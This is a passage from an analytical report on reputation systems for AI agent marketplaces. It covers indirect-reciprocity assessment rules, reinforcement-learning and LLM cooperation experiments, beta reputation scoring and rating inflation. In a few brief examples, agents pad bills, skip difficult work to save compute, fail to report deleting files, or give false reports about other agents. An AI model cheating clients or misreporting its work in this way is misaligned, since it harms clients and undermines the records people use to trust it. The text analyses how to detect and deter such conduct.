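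Suppose that out of every 100 members, 50 are always honest, 10 always cheat and 40 are opportunists, and that buyers catch half of those who cheat. If the opportunists behave honestly, 95 members appear clean, and 90 of them, or 95 percent, are honest. If the opportunists cheat, 75 members appear clean, but only 50 of them, or 67 percent, are honest. A buyer who needs to be 80 percent sure will give valuable jobs to members with clean records in the first case, but to nobody in the second. In the second case a clean record earns opportunists nothing, so they have no reason to stop cheating.

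A group's history determines which of these situations it ends up in. Suppose cheating becomes unusually lucrative for a short time and the opportunists cheat. Afterwards they have less reason to reform, since buyers may already know what they did. Buyers cannot reliably tell them apart from newer members, so they withhold valuable jobs from both. The opportunists among the newer members then have no good reputation to protect, so they cheat too. By the time the original offenders have left, their successors have given buyers new reasons for distrust. Tirole shows that a brief crackdown may achieve nothing, because good conduct has to last long enough for buyers to start trusting the group again.

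The same thing could happen to the agents on a poorly run marketplace or in a large operator's fleet. Tirole's account applies less well to copies of a model. The members of Tirole's groups may share only a reputation, whereas copies share the fault itself, so distrusting all of them may be correct until the developer fixes it. Continuing to distrust a corrected version for its predecessor's failures would be closer to the injustice Tirole describes.

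### Who should hold the record

A marketplace could attach a record to an instance (one running agent with its own memory and instructions), to a model version or to an operator.

| Holder | What its record predicts | Whom it deters | Who may be wrongly blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | Work under its present setup, until something changes | Its operator, if replacing the name is costly | An agent whose operator has since repaired it |
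| Model version | Faults and tendencies that copies share | The developer, who may lose customers | Operators who use the model carefully |
| Operator | Quality of supervision, billing and maintenance | The person or company that profits from cheating | Its sound agents, after one of them fails |

An instance's own record is the most specific guide to its future behavior, but it is often short, and a single update can make it obsolete. The model version's record is longer and covers faults the instance has not yet encountered. The operator's record matters most for deterrence, because the operator receives the money and decides what to change. Recording bad conduct only against instances would let an operator retire the offending agent and keep running the others.

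The best arrangement is probably to store each job once and tag it with all three, along with the type of task and any change to the tools or instructions. Readers could then group the jobs to suit their question. How much weight to give the group's record and how much the individual's depends on how many jobs each has.

### What an identifier proves

These tags are only useful if an operator cannot make them up. Watching the agent work won't show whether a tag is genuine, because the same prompt can lead to different actions on successive runs, as *AI Identity* (2026) points out.

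*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes three tools that could help. Identity binding links an agent or its actions to an existing legal identity, because an agent is not a legal entity itself. Somebody first verifies who the person or company is, then connects that identity to the agent. A marketplace could still keep the operator's name confidential and disclose it only if a client had a legitimate claim. Certification provides assurance about an agent instance's behavior or properties, and an agent ID holds information about the instance.

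Many digital credentials rely on a secret cryptographic key. An agent signs a message with the key, and anybody can check the signature. This proves that the signer had the key, but an operator could have sold the key along with the agent, or kept the key and replaced the rest of the agent. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) similarly objects that ordinary keys guarantee neither the operator's real identity nor the integrity of the agent's code. It proposes verifying the operator by biometrics and treating the program as the agent's identity, with a cryptographic proof that this exact program did the work.

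Such a proof would expose a substituted program, but if an agent's identity is its program, even a small bug fix produces a new agent with no track record. The proof could also miss a change of model. Many agents send requests to a model on another company's servers, and that company could replace the model while the agent's program stayed the same. To rule this out, the proof would have to cover the model as well, or the company hosting it would have to certify which version handled each job.

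*AI Identity* describes credentials that bind an agent to its owner and leave an auditable trail back to a person or organization. Because these credentials survive software updates, they suit a record of the operator better than a record of the instance. They make it harder to reset an identity only if the issuer checks who the owner is and recognizes an owner who applies again. Registering an agent in a public registry such as ERC-8004 does not by itself include that check. An identifier also cannot show that an agent is competent or that its clients' reports are true.

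With reliable tags, the purchasing agent could make better use of the older cleaner's history. It would rely mainly on the 60 jobs since the change of model to judge how accurately the cleaner merges duplicates. It could learn more about the operator from the 340 earlier jobs. If the allegation of a padded bill is true, it should count against the operator whichever model was running at the time, because the operator collected the money.

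## Choosing which past acts count against an agent

The older cleaner's record holds 11 late or faulty jobs and one allegedly padded bill. Suppose the marketplace also logs refusals, and the cleaner once turned away a client that had left two other cleaners unpaid. A simple tally would count 13 marks against the cleaner. But the late or faulty jobs were probably accidents, the padded bill was cheating if the allegation is true, and the refusal only protected the cleaner from a client that might not pay.

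Asking who gained can help tell a failure from a defection. A cleaner earns nothing extra by finishing a job late, but it does by billing for entries it never examined. The test isn't conclusive, because a cleaner that skips difficult entries saves on computing, and the gaps it leaves look like honest mistakes. Another useful clue is whether the agent reported the problem, which the file-deleting agent in Faisal's example did not do.

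A buyer estimating how the next job will go should count every bad outcome, whatever its cause. A further penalty makes sense only for defections, since punishing an agent for an accident it could not have prevented deters nothing.

Refusals are harder to classify. Turning away an honest client and turning away a cheat look identical in a log that lists only what the agent did. To tell them apart, a marketplace needs an assessment rule, which defines the acts that give an agent a good or bad reputation. Game theorists have compared such rules for almost thirty years, mostly in one very simple game.

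### The donation game and image scoring

In the donation game, one agent (the donor) can pay a cost c to give another (the recipient) a larger benefit b. Suppose one data-cleaning agent can spend $2 on computing to send another a table of corrected postcodes that saves the recipient $10. The two will probably never meet again, so a donor that considers only this encounter keeps its $2. If all agents reason this way, none gets a table, although each would gain $8 from giving one and receiving one. When two agents decide at the same time whether to help each other, the donation game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

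Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring*, showed that natural selection can favor helping even if the same two individuals never meet twice, provided help goes to those who have helped others. According to *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, each act of help in their model adds one point to an individual's image score and each refusal subtracts one. Donors help only recipients with a positive score.

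This works only if donors know enough about recipients. Let q be the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record, and suppose that donors help everyone except known defectors. An agent that follows this policy among others like it receives b and pays c, so it earns b − c from one turn in each role. An agent that never helps pays nothing, but receives b only from donors that don't know its record, which gives it (1 − q)b on average. Helping is the better policy if

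b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b.

With the postcode tables, c/b is 2/10, so donors must know the record at least 20% of the time. If sending a table cost $8, they would have to know it at least 80% of the time.

However, image scoring also penalizes donors that refuse to help known defectors. Refusing saves the donor $2 but lowers its own score, so other donors may later refuse it a $10 table. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) point out in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* that agents then have no incentive to defend themselves against defectors. If donors help defectors to protect their own scores, defectors go unpunished. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* cites later models in which image scoring could not keep cooperation stable once agents sometimes failed to help by mistake.

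### Taking the recipient's standing into account

The obvious fix is to consider whom the agent refused to help. The table compares simplified versions of three assessment rules. In each, an agent's latest act as a donor determines whether it is good or bad.

| Donor's act | Recipient's standing | Image scoring | Standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Good | Good | Good | Good |
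| Refuses | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses | Bad | Bad | Good | Good |

Under both the standing and stern judging rules, a donor can refuse to help a recipient with a bad reputation without harming its own. Stern judging also gives a bad reputation to a donor that helps such a recipient.

Suppose five agents, A to E, all start with good reputations and make the following moves.

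| Move | Image scoring | Standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A refuses B | A becomes bad | A becomes bad | A becomes bad |
| 2. C refuses A | C becomes bad | C stays good | C stays good |
| 3. D helps A | D stays good | D stays good | D becomes bad |
| 4. E refuses C | E becomes bad | E becomes bad | E becomes bad |
| 5. A helps B | A becomes good | A becomes good | A becomes good |

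Only A began by refusing an agent that had done nothing wrong. Under image scoring, C and E also lose their good reputations, C for refusing A and E for refusing C, although both withheld help only from agents with bad scores. Under standing and stern judging, C is still good at move 4, so E's refusal is unjustified. Only stern judging gives D a bad reputation for its generosity. Under all three rules, A regains its good reputation as soon as it helps a good agent, and an agent that failed to help by accident can recover in the same way.

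Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, simulated 100 agents that copied the most successful strategies. Help gave the recipient five times what the helper lost, and 1 percent of acts and judgments went wrong. When everyone shared the same opinion of each agent, average cooperation was about 96 percent under stern judging, 75 percent under standing, 51 percent under image scoring and 24 percent under shunning. Shunning is a harsher rule that gives a bad reputation to anyone who deals with a recipient who has one, whether they help or refuse.

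An assessment rule can also consider whether the donor was already in good or bad standing. This gives eight cases to judge (two standings for each party and two possible acts) and therefore 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. An agent must also decide whether to help for each of the four pairs of standings, which gives 16 ways of acting and 256 × 16 = 4,096 combinations of assessment rule and way of acting. *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms* reports that only eight of these combinations sustain cooperation against every alternative strategy. Researchers call them the leading eight, after an analysis by Ohtsuki and Iwasa. They keep average payoffs close to the maximum of b − c even when agents make mistakes and the recipient gains only slightly more from help than the donor gives up.

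All of the leading eight rules count helping a good recipient as good and refusing one as bad, and all of them let a good donor stay good after refusing a bad recipient. They therefore agree on five of the eight possible cases. They differ on the other three, which involve help given to a bad recipient and refusals between two bad agents. The group includes standing and stern judging but not image scoring, because image scoring counts justified refusals as bad.

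### When agents keep separate records

These results assume that everyone agrees about who is good. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and colleagues, 2025) derives precise conditions for stability when agents make errors, but it too considers only public assessments. A purchasing agent that relies on its own memory may disagree with other buyers about the same cleaner. Even a public registry may not prevent such disagreement, since ERC-8004 leaves readers to interpret the feedback.

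Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) found in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* that most of the leading eight strategies stop being stable once agents misperceive some of what they see. Even when one of these strategies takes hold, cooperation may fall considerably if errors are common. According to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, an initial disagreement about one agent can spread because it affects how observers judge whoever deals with that agent next.

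How often observers disagree about an agent depends heavily on the rule they use to judge it. Suppose two observers watch every act, and in 2 percent of cases exactly one of them misreads it. Under image scoring, they will disagree about roughly 2 percent of agents at any time, because each new act replaces the old judgment. Under stern judging, if they disagree about a recipient, they will also disagree about the donor. If the donor helps, the observer who thinks the recipient is good will approve and the other will not. If the donor refuses, the reverse happens. Only another misreading can bring them back into agreement, and that is as rare as the misreadings that divide them.

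If d is the share of agents they disagree about, the share after every agent has acted once more is therefore

0.98d + 0.02(1 − d).

If two observers start in full agreement, their rate of disagreement, d, reaches 17 percent after 10 rounds and 44 percent after 50. It then approaches 50 percent, where knowing one observer's opinion doesn't help predict the other's. A lower error rate delays this but doesn't prevent it. The standing rule falls between the other two rules, because both observers approve of a donor that helps, so disagreement spreads only through refusals.

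In simulations by Pires and colleagues, a rule close to stern judging produced the most cooperation when reputations were public and almost none when they were private. A rule close to image scoring produced moderate cooperation in both cases. The best rule for a marketplace with one shared record may therefore be a poor choice for agents that each keep their own records.

### Imposing a good rule on learning agents

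Agents also have to learn that a good reputation is worth having. In the simulations by Pires and colleagues, agents chose among three ready-made strategies, one of which was to help only good recipients. The agents in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) instead used Q-learning, keeping a running estimate of each action's value in each situation and usually picking the action with the highest estimate.

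Ten Q-learning agents met in random pairs, saw each other's reputations and played a prisoner's dilemma. A central observer applied stern judging, with an error rate of one in a thousand. Training lasted 10,000 episodes of 200 encounters each. When the benefit of cooperation was five times the cost, the agents mostly defected and did hardly any better than under a useless rule that labeled everyone bad. Models in which agents copy successful neighbors predict as much as 70 to 75 percent cooperation at that ratio. Even when the benefit was ten times the cost, the Q-learners' cooperation reached only about 40 percent.

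A good reputation has no value until others act on it. If everyone else ignores reputations, an agent that helps loses something and gets nothing in return. Universal defection therefore remains an equilibrium under stern judging, and agents that start by acting almost at random tend to end up all defecting.

Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they seeded the population with fixed agents that always helped good partners and refused bad ones. When these made up 20 percent of the population, the other agents reliably learned to cooperate, and most adopted the same policy. Seeding did not help under the useless rule, so the fixed agents needed meaningful reputations to respond to.

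The other remedy was an intrinsic reward, meaning an addition to what the agent earns in the game. Each agent received a weighted average of its real payoff and the payoff it would have earned against a copy of itself. If the weight on the imagined payoff is w, helping changes the agent's reward by

(1 − w)(−c) + w(b − c) = wb − c.

Helping is therefore worthwhile whenever w is greater than c/b, even for an agent that ignores reputations. If the benefit is five times the cost, a weight above one-fifth is enough. The intrinsic reward alone raised cooperation to 75 percent at most, partly because agents did not always agree on what the labels meant. Some learned to help partners labeled "bad" and refuse those labeled "good". Combining the reward with only 5 percent seeding raised cooperation to at least 90 percent.

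The task became much harder when the agents had to judge one another. After each encounter, a randomly chosen third agent assigned the reputations and earned nothing for judging well. Without help, the agents learned to always defect. Seeding half the population produced only 30 percent cooperation among the learners, and adding the intrinsic reward raised this to 80 percent. The agents settled on image scoring in about three-quarters of cases, although the researchers had begun with stern judging because theory favored it.

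Other learning agents have made better use of reputations. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, used agents with neural networks instead of tables and judged them by an adapted version of stern judging. This rule increased cooperation in games with mixed motives. But the agents also trained on games in which cooperating was each agent's own best choice, which may have helped.

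Dasgupta and Musolesi combined reputation with punishment and partner choice. Direct punishment, where an agent gives up some of its payoff to reduce its partner's, worked better when agents also had reputations and could choose partners. Punishment by third parties led to more cooperation than direct punishment did, but populations that used direct punishment earned more overall. A marketplace already lets agents choose their partners, which the Q-learners above could not do.

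### Rewarding agents for a good name

A designer can also make reputation part of what agents learn to maximize. Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with a method called LR2 in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They placed 400 agents on a grid, where each played against its four neighbors. Each agent learned one policy for cooperating or defecting and another for rating its neighbors between 0 and 1. An agent's reputation was a running average of the ratings its neighbors gave it.

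The agent then learned from an adjusted payoff, [β + (1 − β)P] × r, where r is its payoff in the game, P is its reputation from 0 to 1, and β is the share of r it keeps regardless of reputation. With β at one-half, an agent with a perfect reputation keeps its whole payoff and an agent with none keeps half. In one version of the game, each agent got 1 if both cooperated, and an agent that defected against a cooperator got 1.3. A defector with no reputation would therefore learn from a payoff of 0.65, compared with 1 for each of two cooperators with perfect reputations.

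The second policy, which assigns the ratings, learned from how much better or worse each neighbor treated the agent than its other neighbors did. It also lost points when its rating of a neighbor differed from other agents' ratings. Some pressure to agree increased cooperation, but too much could reduce it.

The table shows cooperation after training in two prisoner's dilemmas. In the milder one, an agent that cheated a cooperator gained 1.1 and the victim lost 0.1. In the harder one, the cheater gained 1.3 and the victim lost 0.3.

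| Method | Milder dilemma | Harder dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Agents see only neighbors' past acts | 0% | 0% |
| Agents also see reputations | 95% | 0% |
| LR2: reputation also changes the reward | 100% | 98% |

Information about reputation was enough to get the agents to cooperate when the reward for cheating was only slightly higher than the reward for cooperating. When the difference was larger, the agents cooperated only if the designer changed what they learned from.

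*Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) also rewards agents for their reputations. Its agents are not language models but learn by deep Q-learning, which replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network. In the prisoner's dilemma, 15 agents played at randomly drawn tables of five, each choosing one action to use against everyone at its table. Cooperators earned a positive judgment from everyone who saw them. Defectors earned a negative judgment from tablemates that had cooperated and no judgment from those that had also defected. The rule therefore penalizes defection only against cooperators. It resembles standing, except that whether a defection counts depends on the other agent's action in the current round instead of its reputation.

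Agents then gossiped by averaging their opinions with those of other agents within a certain distance. Wu and Silva compared no gossip, gossip with nearby agents and gossip with everyone. Agents cooperated in about 95 percent of rounds when they had reputations, however far the gossip spread, and defected when they had none. Gossip probably added little because each agent saw four others in every round and soon knew most of the population.

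The reward explains much of this success. Defecting earned one extra point whatever the others did, while reputation added between −1 and +1 to each round's reward. An agent that kept a perfect reputation instead of the worst possible one gained two points a round, twice the extra point from defecting.

Gossip mattered more in a game called Harvest, where ten agents gathered apples that stopped growing back if the agents stripped an area bare. Agents could also fire a beam that temporarily removed another agent from play. Doing this counted against the shooter unless the target had a bad reputation. The average agent collected more than 110 apples with reputations and about 50 without. Agents collected the most apples when they shared opinions with everyone, but the apples were divided less equally, perhaps because agents could not escape a bad reputation.

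### Learning a rule from the game alone

A seller's operator would have no reason to add either kind of bonus to its own agent's reward. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to do without one. Their method, COOPER, has three parts:

- A gossip module combines an agent's opinions with those of its neighbors in a social network.
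- A policy uses the resulting opinion of the current partner, along with the agent's own reputation, to choose an action.
- An interaction module revises the opinion after the encounter, using the last two rounds with that partner.

Training adjusts all three together, so it improves an opinion only when that helps the agent earn more in the game. The researchers tested COOPER in the donation game and in a grid game where picking up a coin of the partner's color gives the agent one point and takes two from the partner. They compared it with LR2 and with PPO, a standard training method with no reputation module, in populations where every agent learned from scratch. They left out other reputation methods that need a rule given in advance.

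COOPER agents cooperated more than either baseline in the donation game, but how much more depended on the size of the network and the agents' initial opinions of each other. In a network with a few well-connected hubs, ten agents cooperated 72.6 percent of the time. After the same number of training steps, 30 agents cooperated 39.8 percent of the time and 60 agents 33.6 percent. Song and colleagues suspect that gossip travels too slowly in larger networks. The ten agents cooperated most when they began with neutral opinions of each other, and only 38 percent of the time when they began with the best possible opinions.

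The agents also learned a rule unlike any of the leading eight. When all the agents were connected to one another, they tended to defect against partners they had just cooperated with and to cooperate with those they had just defected against. Song and colleagues illustrate this with two agents and a simplified rule. Each agent cooperates if its opinion of the other is neutral or better. It lowers that opinion by one point each time it cooperates and raises it by one point each time it defects.

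With b = 0.5 and c = 0.3, both agents cooperate in the first round and earn 0.2 each. Their opinions then drop, so both defect and earn nothing, which restores the opinions to neutral. They average 0.1 per round, half of what they would earn by always cooperating. Song and colleagues conclude that the rule is stable because an agent that defects once and then returns to the rule gains 0.5 but loses 0.3 in the next round, so it ends up no better off.

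But in this simplified version, an agent's opinion of its partner depends only on what the agent itself did. A partner that always defected would collect 0.5 every other round, or 0.25 per round on average, without hurting its reputation. A population can therefore learn to cooperate part of the time without learning to hold defections against defectors.

### Language models that judge and gossip

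Language-model agents can read and write about conduct without any training in the game. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025), 20 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini used a system called RepuNet. After each encounter, an agent wrote short descriptions of its partner and itself, scored each of them between −1 and 1, and decided whether to gossip and whether to stay connected to the partner. No formula or fixed assessment rule determined the scores.

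The agents played a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (3, 0, 5 and 1), decided whether to join an energy-saving program, and made investment deals that one side could break. The table shows how often they cooperated in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
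| Gossip but no stored reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Most of the gain came from agents' own records of their partners, and gossip added two to four percentage points. About 90 percent of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive, so agents would have heard little about bad partners from it.

RepuNet began with some agents instructed to put the group's welfare first. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) objects that these altruists make it a poor test of cooperation among purely self-interested agents. The altruists may have served the same role as the seeded agents in the Q-learning experiments. Asking an agent to assess its own reputation may also hint that it should behave well. The choice of model could matter too, since GPT-4o Mini cooperated far more than GPT-5 Nano in Affonso's games, although Ren and colleagues did test three other models.

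If no one specifies an assessment rule, the language model applies its own. Pires and colleagues gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of somebody helping or refusing to help, and asked whether that person was good or bad. Almost all the models approved of helping a good recipient and disapproved of refusing one. Most also approved of helping a bad recipient, but they disagreed about refusing one. Some models condemned every refusal, as image scoring does, while others excused refusals to help bad recipients. In most model families, newer and larger versions excused these refusals more often.

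Only one model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, came close to stern judging. Two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, applied very different rules. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, so the rankings matter less than the disagreement. Two purchasing agents could read the same log and reach opposite conclusions about a cleaner that turned clients away. Nearly all the models also judged people somewhat differently depending on the gender and cultural background their names suggested.

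Telling the models to promote cooperation did not solve this. The four models that received this instruction all moved towards image scoring, so they became less willing to excuse justified refusals. In the researchers' simulations with public reputations, image scoring produced less cooperation than the standing rule. A marketplace would do better to write down its assessment rule than to give agents a goal and let them infer a rule from it.

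### What an open market may lack

Most of these experiments took place in small, closed populations. Their agents could not leave and return under new names, and nearly every act was plainly cooperation or defection. But a cleaner may turn down work because it is busy or the price is too low, and neither reason is evidence of bad character.

Wu and Silva also assume that agents report their opinions truthfully. When Song and colleagues let agents manipulate what they told others, cooperation among ten COOPER agents fell from 72.6 to 47 percent. An assessment rule can't correct for a false report about what an agent did. It may even spread the damage, because the report can also change how observers judge the next agent that deals with the one falsely accused.

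The designers also chose what agents learned from, or added well-behaved agents to the population. In a market, individual operators control these things. A marketplace cannot make a seller's agent value its reputation more than its operator's income. It could run its own agents, but making up 20 percent of a 5,000-agent market would take 1,000 of them. Showing reputations to every buyer by default might take fewer resources and still make reputation count, since sellers wouldn't have to discover whether anyone uses them.

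A marketplace can more easily supply the information that an assessment rule needs. For each refusal, it should record the cleaner's act and the client's standing before the dispute. If it used the client's later standing, a cleaner could refuse an honest client and then damage that client's reputation to justify the refusal.

Standing is probably the safest of the three rules for such a market. Image scoring would penalize the older cleaner for turning away a client that left others unpaid, and stern judging would give a bad reputation to a cleaner that accepted the client, perhaps after asking for payment in advance. Standing would do neither. Stern judging produced more cooperation in simulations where everyone had the same opinion of each agent, but buyers who also rely on their own experience will often disagree.

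The standing rule needs one change before a market can use it. In the donation game, an agent can harm a bad recipient only by withholding help. In a market, a cleaner can also accept a client's deposit and never do the work, and the rule, read literally, would excuse this if the client had a bad reputation. The rule should excuse only declining the job or stopping work over an unpaid bill. If the older cleaner billed for entries it never examined, that should count as a defection no matter how badly the client had treated others.

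## Turning a record into an estimate of reliability

Once the purchasing agent has decided which jobs count as failures, it has to turn the tally into a forecast for the next job. The obvious method, dividing successes by jobs, ignores the length of the record. A cleaner that succeeded in 5 of 5 jobs scores 100 percent and one that succeeded in 48 of 50 scores 96 percent, although the second record is much stronger evidence of reliability. A cleaner that fails one job in five would still get through its first five jobs without a failure about a third of the time.

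Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a method that allows for this. It has three steps.

1. Before looking at the record, treat every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior.
2. Weight each possible rate p by how well it explains the record. For s successes and f failures, the weight is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ. The weighted rates form a beta distribution, which gives the system its name.
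3. Take the average of the weighted rates, which comes to (s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

The result is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The cleaner with 5 of 5 now scores 6/7, or 86 percent, and the one with 48 of 50 scores 49/52, or 94 percent. The older cleaner, with 388 good jobs out of 400, scores 97 percent.

The beta distribution also shows how uncertain each score is. There is a 95 percent chance that the first cleaner's true success rate is above 61 percent, and the same chance that the second cleaner's is above 88 percent.

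Clients can combine their evidence by adding up their successes and failures, as long as nobody counts the same job twice. Jøsang and Ismail also allow partial credit, so a job that was accurate but late could count as half a success and half a failure.

### Borrowing evidence from similar agents

A uniform prior gives a cleaner with no record a score of 50 percent. That is far too low if most new cleaners do good work, and too high if most of them don't. A better starting point is the record of similar agents, such as those that run on the same model or belong to the same operator. If g is the group's success rate and k is the number of jobs that the group's record should count for, the estimate becomes

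(s + kg)/(s + f + k).

The uniform prior is the special case where g is one-half and k is 2. The table shows how the starting point changes the estimate when k is 25.

| Cleaner's own record | Uniform prior | Group succeeds 92% of the time | Group succeeds 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jobs | 50% | 92% | 60% |
| 5 of 5 | 86% | 93% | 67% |
| 48 of 50 | 94% | 95% | 84% |
| 388 of 400 | 97% | 97% | 95% |

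With five jobs, the group matters more than the cleaner's own work. With 400, it hardly matters.

The right value of k depends on how much the group's members differ. If g is their average success rate and v is the variance of their success rates, k is g(1 − g)/v − 1. In a group that averages 92 percent, the group's record is worth about 28 jobs if the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, and about 6 if it is 10 points. Near-identical copies of one model have similar success rates, so their shared record should count for a lot. But the buyer has to estimate g carefully, because copies can fail together.

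### Giving old jobs less weight

The formula assumes that an agent's success rate never changes. Jøsang and Ismail relax this with a forgetting factor, which shrinks the old evidence each time a new job arrives. With a factor of 0.9, a job counts as 1 when it is new, 0.9 after the next job, 0.81 after the one after that, and so on. The total can never exceed

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

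However long the agent works, its record never holds more than ten jobs' worth of evidence.

Forgetting lets the score respond quickly when an agent changes. Suppose a cleaner has completed 400 jobs without a failure, then its operator switches to a cheaper model and the next five jobs all fail. The cleaner still scores 98.5 percent without forgetting, but only 58 percent with a forgetting factor of 0.9.

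The disadvantage is that ten jobs' worth of evidence can't distinguish good agents from excellent ones. Even a perfect record scores at most 11/12, or 92 percent. A cleaner that fails one job in 20 would average about 88 percent, and one that fails one in 500 would average about 91 or 92 percent. A single failure lowers either score by around 8 points, so bad luck would often put the better cleaner behind. A padded bill would also lose nine-tenths of its weight within 22 jobs, even if a defection should count for longer.

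With a factor of 0.99, the estimate keeps up to 100 jobs' worth of evidence and responds more slowly to changes. If the marketplace logs model changes, a buyer can count the jobs since the last change in full and use the earlier ones as a prior, as it would a group's record, instead of forgetting at a steady rate.

### Rare disasters

An average counts a late file and a destroyed database as one failure each. Suppose one cleaner fails in 4 percent of jobs, at a cost to the client of $200 per failure, and another fails in 1 percent, at $20,000 per failure. The second has the better score, but its failures cost an average of $200 per job, compared with $8 for the first. A buyer should estimate the rate of each kind of failure separately and multiply it by what that failure would cost.

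Most records contain no cases of the worst kinds of failure, and their absence is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If a data-cleaning agent had a 3 percent chance of destroying the client's data on every job, it would still have a 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, chance of completing 100 jobs without doing so. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, 100 clean jobs are therefore compatible with any rate up to about 3 percent. If each failure cost $20,000, a 3 percent rate would mean an expected loss of $600 per job.

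A record of n jobs without a failure rules out only failure rates above roughly 3/n. If none of the older cleaner's 400 jobs destroyed any data, that limit is about 0.75 percent. Lowering it to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 clean jobs, all done under conditions in which data could have been destroyed.

The beta formula doesn't solve this. After 100 clean jobs it gives a risk of 1/102, or about 1 percent, but only because the prior includes one imaginary failure. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the estimated risk can never fall below 8 percent. For rare disasters, a buyer should count old jobs as fully as recent ones, and rely less on the record than on limiting the damage, for example by giving the cleaner a copy of the database.

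### Separate records for different tasks and stakes

An agent can be good at one kind of work and poor at another. Kokkodis and Ipeirotis (2015) showed that reputation scores can predict performance better when they account for job category, as Filippas, Horton and Golden note in *Reputation Inflation* (2019). Chishti and colleagues' hypothetical debugging agent has done 500 jobs, but its audits are poorly tested, so its overall score would mislead anyone who used it to hire an auditor.

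The size of the job also matters, because an agent usually has more to gain by cheating on a bigger one. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales.

Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving feedback more weight when the transaction was worth more. This stops trivial jobs from dominating the score, but it still produces a single number. Suppose a cleaner has done 200 jobs worth $10 each, all successfully, and two worth $5,000 each, one of which failed. If every job counts equally, the beta formula gives 99 percent. Weighted by value, the cleaner's success rate is 58 percent. For the two large jobs alone, the formula gives 50 percent.

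Two large jobs are a thin record, and the small jobs are useful evidence too, since they show at least that the cleaner can do the work. The buyer could count all 200 small jobs together as four successful large ones. The estimate for the next large job would then be (1 + 4 + 1)/(2 + 4 + 2), or 75 percent. The buyer has to judge how many large jobs the small ones should count as, unless the marketplace has data on how well small jobs have predicted large ones.

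### Silent clients and generous ones

These calculations are only as accurate as the reports they use. Some reports are forged, and forgery needs separate remedies, but honest clients also distort the record.

Clients who leave no rating distort the record. Nosko and Tadelis (2015) found that the median eBay seller had 100 percent positive ratings, and that a seller at 98.2 percent was near the bottom tenth. Yet more transactions led to a dispute than to a negative rating. Hui and colleagues, citing the same study, point out that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one.

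Suppose a cleaner fails 10 of 100 jobs, and 80 percent of satisfied clients leave a rating but only 40 percent of dissatisfied ones do. Its record will have 72 positive ratings and 4 negative ones, which suggests a failure rate of about 5 percent instead of 10. A marketplace that knows both response rates can divide each count by the matching rate to recover the 90 successes and 10 failures. If it doesn't know them, it can divide the positive ratings by all jobs, including unrated ones, as Nosko and Tadelis did. The result, 72 percent, understates the success rate, but it allows a fairer comparison between cleaners whose clients have similar rating habits. An agent marketplace might avoid the problem by requiring a report on every job, since software can fill in a form with little effort.

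Clients also distort ratings by becoming more generous over time, and full reporting would not stop this. Filippas and colleagues studied an online labor market where 82 percent of employers left feedback. Between early 2007 and May 2016, the average rating rose from 3.74 to 4.85 stars out of five, and the share of jobs with a perfect rating rose from 33 to 85 percent. Ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces they examined.

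To test whether workers had improved, the researchers compared the star ratings with what employers wrote. They trained a model on early reviews to predict the rating from the text, then applied it to later ones. The text had also become more positive, but much less so than the stars, and the researchers attribute more than half of the increase in ratings over six years to lower standards. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

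For ten months the marketplace also asked employers for a private opinion that it promised not to show to workers or other employers. About 15 percent privately said they would probably or definitely not hire the worker again, while fewer than 4 percent gave three stars or less in public. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28 percent publicly gave the worker more than four stars. Over those months, private opinions got worse while public ratings of the same jobs got slightly better.

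Filippas and colleagues think employers are reluctant to give low ratings because they don't want to harm a worker's prospects or deal with an angry worker. As low ratings become rarer, each one does the worker more damage, so employers become even more reluctant to give them. When the marketplace began publishing averages of the private scores, those scores immediately started to rise, although the written reviews hardly changed. Workers usually couldn't tell who had given which score, so fear of retaliation was probably not the only motive.

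A buyer can partly correct for rating inflation by comparing each rating with others from the same period. Four stars was above average in early 2007, but between 2014 and 2016 it put a job in the bottom 9 percent. The buyer can also read the written reviews, which takes an employer some time but an AI agent only seconds. Private feedback helps as long as it has no consequences for the worker, so it is of limited use in a public record.

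It is unclear whether AI agents would be equally generous. They have less reason to fear angering a counterparty, but most of the gossip in one of Ren and colleagues' RepuNet games was positive.

### Finding a hidden saboteur

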